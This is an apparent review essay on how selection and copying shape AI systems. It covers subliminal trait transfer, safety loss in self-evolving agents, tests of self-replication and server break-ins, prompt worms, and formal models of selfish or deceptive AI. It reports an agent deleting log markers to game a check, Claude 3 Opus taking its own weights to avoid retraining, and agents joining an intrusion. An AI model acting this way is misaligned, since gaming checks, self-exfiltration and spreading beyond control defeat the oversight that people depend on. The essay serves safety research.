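Training a successor on a model's outputs can also transmit traits that the outputs never mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the basic experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone, and the student starts to name owls when asked about animals. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), later studies found that harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

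Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' shared starting point. The teacher's weights differ slightly from the original model's, which affects all its outputs, including numbers. If the student starts from the original model's weights, learning to imitate the numbers moves its weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's. If it starts from different weights, imitating the numbers may not have that effect. In the 2025 experiments, transfer failed between models that had started from independent random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared starting point is required.

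This condition now seems too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. They counted how many students became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
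|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can occur between models that don't share starting weights, but in the Pythia family it is usually much weaker than between models that do. The difference was smaller in another family, OLMo, where the median rise was 9.6 points within the same model and 2.5 points between models with different starting weights and training data.

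Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher had. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. A slight tendency to use certain numbers more often can apparently transmit much of a preference for owls without any coded message, and a person checking the data would be unlikely to notice it.

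Distillation can thus cause models to inherit traits that nobody chose to copy, most strongly when the models are closely related. This happens without selection, so a company that trains each new model on the previous one's outputs could pass on an unwanted trait even if the trait had no effect on which models it kept.

### Selection and drift in agents that become less safe

A self-modifying agent could lose a safety property because less safe variants outcompete safer ones, or because nothing preserves the property. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected several examples of such losses in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm.

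| What changed | Effect on safety | Did variants compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Safety scores fell in every model tested | No |
| A coding agent's memory, over three rounds | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | No |
| A customer-service agent's memory, over 100 rounds | Behaviour was stable, then became much less safe by round 60 | No, but ratings affected which actions it repeated |
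| A workflow for coding tasks, over 20 rounds | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Yes, for coding scores |

In the first case, training on one kind of task seems to have weakened what the models had learned about refusing other kinds. Competition among models cannot explain this loss, since each model replaced its own earlier version. The loss also does not look like drift in the biologist's sense, which is random and could go either way. In the Price equation, it belongs to the transmission term. Random changes to a carefully trained property might also weaken it more often than strengthen it, as happened to the story in Hintze's lineage.

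The coding agent's weights did not change. It stored strategies from past tasks and received them as part of its prompt. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat these memories only as references, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, so at least part of the loss came from relying on the memories. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks, mainly because of experience about carrying out tasks. This again suggests that the decline was a side effect of learning rather than a result of competition.

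The customer-service agent is closer to selection. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Success made one action more common than others, as in Skinner's account of learning, but there was still only one agent. Chance also mattered, because the change followed a single incident.

The workflow clearly underwent selection among variants. An optimiser generated different workflows and kept the one that scored best on coding problems. The winner made three attempts at each problem and then chose among them. When asked for malicious software, it tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most harmful. Greater harmfulness therefore seems to have been a side effect of selecting for a step that improved ordinary coding. But Shao and colleagues compared the winner only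 with the first workflow. If the losing workflows had become just as unsafe, selection would not explain the change.

Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the score rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools, and a program detected such claims using special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers and received a perfect score. Selection did not create this edit, since an agent wrote it, but any procedure that favours high scores would give such an agent more descendants.

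*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues in general terms that selection removes safety measures whenever the criterion for success ignores safety, because these measures put agents at a disadvantage. It calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but the result is the same whether selection or a side effect of training causes the 1% loss. The argument also applies only to safety measures that lower an agent's score, and refusing to write malicious software doesn't lower the score on a benchmark that has no such tasks.

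Selection can also preserve a fault after someone has found it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes experiments in which new tests exposed a failure, but the faulty program could still rank above a correct repair in the archive because of scores from the old tests. Rescoring the whole archive on the new tests would be an obvious precaution.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues did not show that particular failures came from self-modification rather than chance or other causes. Repeated runs with unmodified agents as controls would help answer this. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers could run the same self-modifying system twice, choosing parents by score in one run and at random in the other. If safety fell equally in both, selection would not be the cause. If it fell faster in the run with selection by score, the next step would be to find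 out which trait had led to high scores.

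## Computer worms and AI models that copy themselves

Agents such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine improve their successors, but only inside a program that researchers run. Computer viruses and worms, by contrast, have copied themselves onto other people's computers since the 1980s, but the people who write them have made nearly all the improvements.

### Viruses and worms

The computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a computer virus in 1984 as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". A worm spreads across a network without attaching itself to another program. Cohen's definition allows a copy to differ from its parent, but ordinary viruses and worms usually make identical copies.

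In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached about 6,000 computers by a common estimate, or roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. Computers soon ran so many copies that they slowed down or stopped, and their users noticed. A lower reinstallation rate would probably have let the worm spread unnoticed for longer. Selection could have favoured a lower rate if some copies had one, but every copy had the same rate, so the worm got no better at spreading over thousands of copies.

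Copying errors could in principle supply the missing variation, but they are rare, and Ray's point about brittle machine code applies to worms too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one copy in a million contains an error, one error in a thousand leaves the worm working, and one in a hundred of those makes it spread better. A worm would then have to make 100 billion copies, on average, to produce a single improvement.

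New variants therefore come from human authors. The Mirai worm hijacked routers and internet-connected cameras, and in 2016 its operators used them in an attack that cut many users off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies worms at Georgia Tech, explains that Mirai ran on several kinds of chip, but that each new kind required human work. Families of malware change over the years as authors copy and rework successful programs, so the variation is directed and arises between releases, not while a worm spreads.

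Some viruses change their appearance with every copy so that antivirus programs cannot recognise them by a fixed sequence of bytes. Typically, the virus encrypts itself with a new random key each time, and every copy decrypts to the same program when it runs. Suppose a scanner recognises half of the possible forms and deletes those copies. The survivors have forms that the scanner misses, but their offspring get new random forms, and the scanner recognises half of those too. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term in every round. The ability to change form helps the virus survive and every copy inherits it, but its programmer wrote that ability and it does not improve over generations. If copies instead kept most of their parent's form, forms that the scanner missed could become common.

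### Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

An AI agent might do some of the work that malware authors do now. Researchers have been testing for several years whether agents can copy themselves. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, an early report from the Alignment Research Center, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new problems. A single agent can adapt in this sense while it runs, so it could have the ability without any evolution taking place.

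In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told agents to copy themselves to a second machine they were allowed to use. The agent had to work out the steps, transfer its files, and start the model and the harness. A trial succeeded if the copy answered messages and did not depend on the original. The researchers mainly used models with published weights. An agent that relies on a company's server cannot make an independent copy, because the original and the copy both stop if the company switches off the server.

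Of 32 systems tested, 11 copied themselves. One with 14 billion weights succeeded in one of its ten trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 could probably have copied themselves too. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an earlier preprint by the same group, not yet peer-reviewed, that reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models.

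OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the tasks required for replication. Pan and colleagues object that the companies published too little about their harnesses for others to repeat the tests, and that a model may show an ability in one set-up but not another. But the tests also differed in difficulty, since an agent outside a test would have to obtain a machine before copying anything to it.

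RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of these obstacles. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The models succeeded at many components of replication, but the researchers did not consider them a credible threat at the time.

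An agent can score well on the components of a task and still fail at the whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, but that requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. Even an agent that completes each of five steps 80% of the time gets through all five in only 33% of attempts.

Success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

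### Copying onto machines that the agent must break into

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research told agents to gain control of a vulnerable server and set up a working model there. Agents based on the open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, harness and prompt. Agents based on Claude and GPT could not reach their own weights, which stay on company servers, so the researchers gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to copy instead.

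| Model that did the work | Model that it copied | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 | 33% | 15% |

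The headline rates leave out runs where the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but a copy that refuses makes no further copies, so the last column is a closer measure of fitness.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in the table, but that rate also doesn't measure self-replication. The model copied Qwen rather than itself, much as the enzyme in Spiegelman's experiment copied RNA. Any further spread would then have depended on Qwen's own success rate, which was lower.

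Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. At 27% per attempt, Qwen3.6-27B would need about four attempts, on average, to produce one working copy. Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. It refused so often in the third round that only 6 of 421 runs produced a working copy, or about one in 70. The targets differed between rounds, so the falling rates do not show that the copies were getting worse.

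In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new round. In another version, the agent that set up a copy also had to launch the next agent on it, and 2 of 32 runs with the same model produced a working copy. Air and colleagues also ran one chain without the software starting each round, on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on the first machine, and 2 hours and 41 minutes later copies of it were running on the other three. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

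The targets were easy because each had one planted weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally add. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly thought the research valuable but compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous.

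Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people already run AI models. Both points seem right, since the transfers would stand out in an ordinary office network but less so in a data centre full of AI chips. Only such data centres have the hardware to run these models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding suitable servers that an agent could break into.

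These agents also copied themselves because a prompt told them to. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did so for other reasons. In one, over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results depend on rather special circumstances, but they matter here because the ability to self-copy increases a model's numbers only if the model uses it.

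### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread among cheap household devices, which lack powerful chips but are often badly secured. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the company's researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (fragments of text) per second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token answer.

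A separate experiment tested whether a worm controlled by a language model could spread. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put the worm on one of them. Its task was to find the others, copy its program to them and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the sequence.

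GLM-5.2 was not copying its own weights either; it installed a different model, as 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* explains. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, who points out that the capable model ran on separate servers throughout. If someone had switched those servers off, the smaller models would have had to continue the spread alone, which they could not do in the tests.

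Anthropic projected that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expected small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon after. The year-end projection is therefore about repeating a result on a simplified network, and meeting it would not show that a small model could spread through people's homes.

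Nolan reports that the number of infected devices would double every few days, while Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives a doubling time of about one day. Starting from one device, doubling every three days would infect about 1,000 devices in a month. Doubling every day would infect about a billion, which is probably far more than the number of vulnerable devices.

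The post drew immediate criticism. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". According to Nolan, the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Bailey thought the break-in was trivial and that "self-replicating" was a misleading term for a model split across many devices.

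Kurtzer is right that an experiment on unsecured machines cannot show that a model can get past security, but ordinary worms regularly get into household devices. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that Anthropic cites, took over more than two million of them, mostly Android boxes. The more serious gap is that nobody combined the two experiments. In one, a model ran on cheap devices without spreading, and in the other, the model that directed the spread did not run on the devices. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated autonomous spread across real household devices.

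Other experts took the prospect seriously but did not accept the date. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about the summer of 2027 instead, but that Anthropic might know more than he did. Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive, and thinks they will mostly change who builds networks of hijacked devices. *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that the likelihood is unknown. In November, Hintze still thought that a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect because it needs so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

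### Self-spreading prompts

Copying a prompt takes far less computing power than copying a model. As Air and colleagues note, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt in 2024 that spread as a worm among applications built on language models. When one application processed the prompt, it repeated the prompt in its output, which then reached another application. Unlike the seeds that people posted on Reddit, the prompt could spread without anyone being persuaded to pass it on.

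The prompt is the replicator here. It could vary more easily than an ordinary worm, because a language model may reword a text when passing it on, and a reworded instruction often still works. A wording that more models reproduced would leave more copies. However, models also shift texts towards the phrasings they produce most often, so the prompt could drift towards a version that no longer spreads.

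A persona might spread by a more elaborate route. *persona self replication experiment*, a post on LessWrong, reports that a chatbot persona got a model's weights to support it, and then had trouble telling the result from itself. Copies made this way can differ from the original. But the persona's own opinion is a weak test of how faithful a copy is, and the copy would have to produce copies of its own before anyone could tell whether it passed on its differences.

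### Whether the copies could evolve

All these systems involve copying. Whether they meet Lewontin's other requirements depends on which part is considered, because an agent that copies itself to a new machine may bring several parts with it.

| Part | Did it vary in the tests? | Would later copies have the change? | Did the change affect spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, apart from the choice of model | Yes, if the agent copied its own file | No changes to compare |
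| Set-up on the new machine | Yes | Only if the next copy reused it | Air and colleagues did not test this |
| Prompt | Yes, because researchers wrote several versions | Yes, if the agent passed it on | Probably, through refusals |
| Notes | Yes | Yes | They raised success at one step |

The weights are the part most like an ordinary worm, so Hintze classes copying a file of weights as replication that cannot evolve. In some of Palisade's runs the inheritance was even weaker, because the agent downloaded the published weights instead of sending its own. Any change that fine-tuning had made to the parent's weights would have been missing from such a copy, so by the injury test it was a copy of the published file rather than of its parent.

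Air and colleagues found that agents set up their copies in different ways, with varying start-up scripts, file locations and methods of transfer. A reliable script could help a lineage spread if each copy passed it on. But if every agent writes a new script for each machine, the reliable ones are lost, as a shape-changing virus loses its good disguises.

The prompt comes closer to meeting the conditions. The researchers wrote 22 versions, and Qwen's refusal rate depended partly on how the prompt described the task. In the chain across three continents, each copy also forwarded the original prompt to the next. If researchers started many such chains with different prompts, the prompts that produced fewer refusals would probably leave more copies with the same wording. This would be differential survival of replicators, but only among versions that people had written, unless the agents produced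 new ones.

Agents could supply them, which is their main difference from Mirai. In Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, the sort of work that Mirai's programmers had to do by hand. But an agent that solves the same problem again on every machine is only making flexible use of an ability that all the copies share. To build on the solution, an agent would have to save it and pass it on.

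In Anthropic's test of this, instances of the nine-billion-weight model left notes for later ones. Success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is heritable variation that affects a step required for replication. Digital Trends points out that the inheritance is Lamarckian.

The improvement does not require selection, however. If every instance reads its predecessor's notes and adds to them, all of the gain falls under the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would begin if lineages with different notes spread at different rates. Suppose one lineage's notes gave it a success rate of 84% and another's gave it 61%, each copy made the same number of attempts, and nothing else limited their spread. Starting from equal numbers, the first lineage would outnumber the second by about 24 to one after ten generations. The published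 accounts of Anthropic's experiment do not describe any such competition between lineages.

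## Whether selection favours selfish AI agents

If lineages of agents spread at different rates, selection will make some traits more common than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selfishness will be one of them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution.
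2. Competition among companies and among states makes natural selection a strong force on AI systems, perhaps the dominant one.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to act against human interests.

### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, or that of its kin, often at the expense of others. Like Dawkins, he defines selfishness by effects rather than motives, which makes the category very broad. He writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build successors that are more intelligent and happen to be harder to understand. In both examples people made the decision, and the behaviour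 classed as selfish was the AI being useful to them.

The claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions is hard to dispute. Different users want different AIs, developers copy or modify earlier systems, and some systems spread more widely than others. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits an architecture and training data. Hendrycks adds in his lecture slides of the same title that the strength of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is.

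His main evidence that competition erodes safety is the history of AI, in which developers gave up some transparency and control at each step in return for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and could learn other games too, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

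Hendrycks expects selection to keep favouring selfish agents as companies hand more decisions to AIs. He argues that if one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the rival's agent will generally do better because it has more options.

The history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that selection favours selfishness, because none of these systems spread by working against its users. ChatGPT's developers tried to make it refuse dangerous requests, so they still had some reason to care about safety despite competition. The law-breaking agent is hypothetical, and fines or lost customers could make it the worse choice.

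Hendrycks also lists traits that could help many kinds of AI spread: being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power. For example, a company may keep an AI it has built into its daily operations and drop one that is easy to remove.

He then argues that the mechanisms behind animal cooperation would leave humans out. Reciprocity, the exchange of help, lasts only while humans have something to offer, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours relatives, and humans are not related to AIs. Groups made up only of AIs might outcompete groups that include humans. More intelligent AIs might also become more moral, but this would protect people only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

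Hendrycks proposes three kinds of countermeasure. First, developers could design better training objectives. As an example of a bad one, he describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points by circling the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but scored more than agents that raced properly. Second, developers could build in internal safeguards, such as an artificial conscience, and inspect how an AI works. Third, institutions could restrain AIs through regulation or through a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that stops others from behaving selfishly. He says all of these have flaws and recommends combining them so that one covers the gaps in another.

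### Selfish replicators and helpful agents

Hendrycks supports the claim that selection produces selfish behaviour with the examples of lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. He also quotes Dawkins as saying that universal love and the welfare of the species "simply do not make evolutionary sense". But Dawkins was denying that animals evolve for the good of their species. In Dawkins's account, selfish genes also produce bodies whose cells cooperate and bees that die defending the hive.

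A replicator that is selfish in Dawkins's sense can also spread by helping others. If people copy a model because it does excellent work, its weights are selfish in the same sense as a lion's genes.

A gene for killing cubs spreads because a male that kills them fathers more cubs of his own. To apply the example to AI, Hendrycks needs to show that harming people leads to more copies of the agent that harms them. This could happen if the harm goes unnoticed or if the person harmed is not the customer. If buyers notice the harm and can switch to another product, it could lead to fewer copies. Dawkins's principle does not settle which of these will be more common. The *Overview* makes only the more cautious claim that natural selection "often favors selfish characteristics".

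### Hamilton's rule for copies and rivals

Hamilton's work on kin selection gives a more exact test of when helping spreads. A trait for helping is favoured if

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of copies the helper loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helping trait than an average member of the population. Scoring a carrier as 1 and a non-carrier as 0,

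*r* = (recipient's score − population average) / (helper's score − population average)

Suppose two rival models each run half of all agents, and only model A has the helping trait. The trait's frequency in the population is then 0.5. If one A agent gives up one copy so that another A agent gains three, their relatedness, *r*, is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 1. Helping spreads because *r* times the three copies gained is greater than the one copy lost.

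If the recipient runs model B, *r* is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or −1. Helping then reduces model A's share through both A's loss and B's gain. An A agent can even increase A's share by harming B, for example by giving up one copy of A to destroy three of B.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Gain needed if helping costs one copy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the same weights | 1 | More than 1 |
| A full sibling, in animals | 0.5 | More than 2 |
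| A random member of the population | 0 | No gain is enough |
| An agent running the only rival model, with half the population | −1 | No gain is enough |

With many small rivals, relatedness to any one of them is close to zero, so selection would favour neither costly help nor costly harm.

Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's rule when he writes that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness. Relatedness has to exceed that ratio. His conclusion about humans still holds, because people do not carry a model's weights, so kin selection does not favour models that help them.

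He also expects kin selection to make AIs favour one another over humans, but this does not follow. Two rival language models resemble each other far more than either resembles a person, but general resemblance is not relatedness in Hamilton's sense. Models that compete for the same computers are not kin merely because they are alike. Rivals built from a common base model might help each other if they inherited a helping tendency that other competitors lack. Kin selection would then favour cooperation within that family of models, but not among AIs in general.

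### The "self" when thousands of instances share a file

For Dawkins, the selfish entity is the replicator. When thousands of instances run from one file of weights, the replicator is the file. An instance that stops so that two others can run increases the number of running copies. The instances are like cells in one body, which share a genome and many of which die while the body lives on.

Selection among files therefore does not favour an instance that avoids being switched off, unless switching it off reduces the number of copies people make later. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove AI would spread because companies kept using the product. An instance's resistance to shutdown would matter only if it affected that continued use.

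People also copy other parts of an agent besides its weights, such as its notes. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents with the same weights but different notes. Each week, the operator replaces the notes of the 50 lowest scorers with copies of the notes of the 50 highest. The notes then compete to be copied, even though the weights are identical. Notes with instructions to hide useful results from other agents could spread, because they lower the others' scores. If the operator instead gave each team of agents a common set of notes and copied the notes of the best teams, notes that encouraged sharing would do better.

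Cooperation among copies can also harm everyone else. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention an OpenAI evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents with similar weights and instructions may act together simply because they respond alike, without having been selected to help one another, so this incident is not evidence of kin selection.

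### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He wanted to see a model with two assumptions.

People copy and recommend AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. AIs will therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while, and Cowen doubts that most people want a ruthless assistant.

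The other assumption is that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which one party pays another according to results. Cowen thinks such contracts might get ideal work from a risk-neutral AI, which cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse AI would do too little, but still a fair amount under many conditions. If an AI did nothing useful, people might stop investing in it.

Cowen was right that human choices belong in the basic model, since they affect which AIs leave copies. But an AI can please people without benefiting them, which is Hendrycks's worry about AIs that only appear useful. Contracts also require the payer to measure the results and the AI to respond to the payment. The two models that followed in 2026 include human choices but not full contracts of this kind.

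### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

In the model that Harris published in April 2026, AIs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. The possible programs form an infinite tree. A program *m* designs program *n* with probability *Q*, which depends only on how *m* works. The computing power that people allocate to *m*'s descendants is its fitness, *f*. The amount of program *n* in the next generation is

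the sum over all parents *m* of *Q* × *f* × (current amount of *m*)

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and can reverse. In Harris's tree, a successor may have little in common with its parent, and evolution never returns to an earlier program.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. He calculates it by averaging the descendants' fitness within each generation and taking the geometric mean of those averages over time. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 1.5⁹, or about 38, so B's descendants outnumber A's by about 13 to one even though A was fitter than B.

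Harris proves several results about such trees:

- A descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.
- Without further assumptions, average fitness can fall towards zero.
- Suppose every program has at least a probability *η* (eta) of designing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness. With *η* at 10%, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness may fluctuate for ever.
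- Suppose instead that every program has at least a probability *η* of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value.

In the last case, locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population. Similarly, some lineages in Hintze's experiment survived because they had stopped mutating.

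Under Fisher's theorem, average fitness never falls but cannot rise above the best value present at the start. Harris's result allows fitness to pass that value, but it requires the locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, and fitness may fall along the way. Without the upper limit, programs with very low fitness can remain a large part of the population.

Harris applies the model to deception by dividing fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading human evaluators. He assumes that the parts add together and evolve independently. Under the locked-copy condition, the population approaches the maximum of both. For example, if capability can contribute at most 3 and deception at most 1, an honest AI with full capability has a fitness of 3 and an equally capable deceptive one has 4. If the two types start in equal numbers and each lineage copies itself exactly,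 the deceptive AIs outnumber the honest ones by about 18 to one after ten generations.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception gives AIs an advantage without making them less capable. If evaluators caught deceptive AIs often enough, or if deception interfered with useful work, selection could favour honesty. The model is still a useful reply to Cowen, because it shows that AIs can evolve to deceive people even while people decide how much computing power each AI gets.

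Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This could reduce selection for deceiving people, but he acknowledges that AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed markers from its logs fooled this kind of automated check.

AIs can also be highly fit without being good for people. Harris shows that if the average benefit at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously, expected benefit approaches its value at maximum fitness, whether that value is good or bad. This result fails if one rare program could do unlimited harm. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, alliances, and any response by AIs to what people do.

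### Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AIs

Lo and Zhao ask whether helping people could spread among AIs even when it slows their replication. In their model, each AI instance either provides a service to people, which they call the aligned action, or spends all its resources on replication. A lineage's heritable trait is the share *f* of its instances that take the aligned action.

In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*), where *c* is now the fraction of its resources that it uses to help. With probability *p*, every instance in the lineage fails at once, perhaps because of a flaw in the shared weights or infrastructure, and the instances then need someone to restore them.

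In the simplest case, people restore only aligned instances, each restored instance leaves one copy, and AIs cannot restore themselves. The lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *cf*))

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or when *f* = 1 if *p*/*c* is greater than one. With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10 and *m* = 2, selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help people.

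| Share of instances that help people | Copies per instance in a normal generation | Copies per instance after a shared failure | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Helping people works as insurance in this model. Selection favours it only because the copies share a single file of weights and so fail together, which makes the lineage more vulnerable. If 5% of instances instead failed independently in every generation, a self-directed instance would leave 1.90 copies on average and an aligned one 1.76, so selection would favour a lineage that never helped people.

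The insurance loses value if people restore the wrong instances or if AIs can recover alone. Let *s* be the probability that people restore an aligned instance, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let *h* be the AIs' own capacity for recovery as a fraction of what people provide. With *r* = 2*s* − 1, selection favours the share

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*

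or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The following shares again use *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10.

| Accuracy of human restoration (*s*) | AIs' own recovery capacity (*h*) | Favoured share of helpful instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
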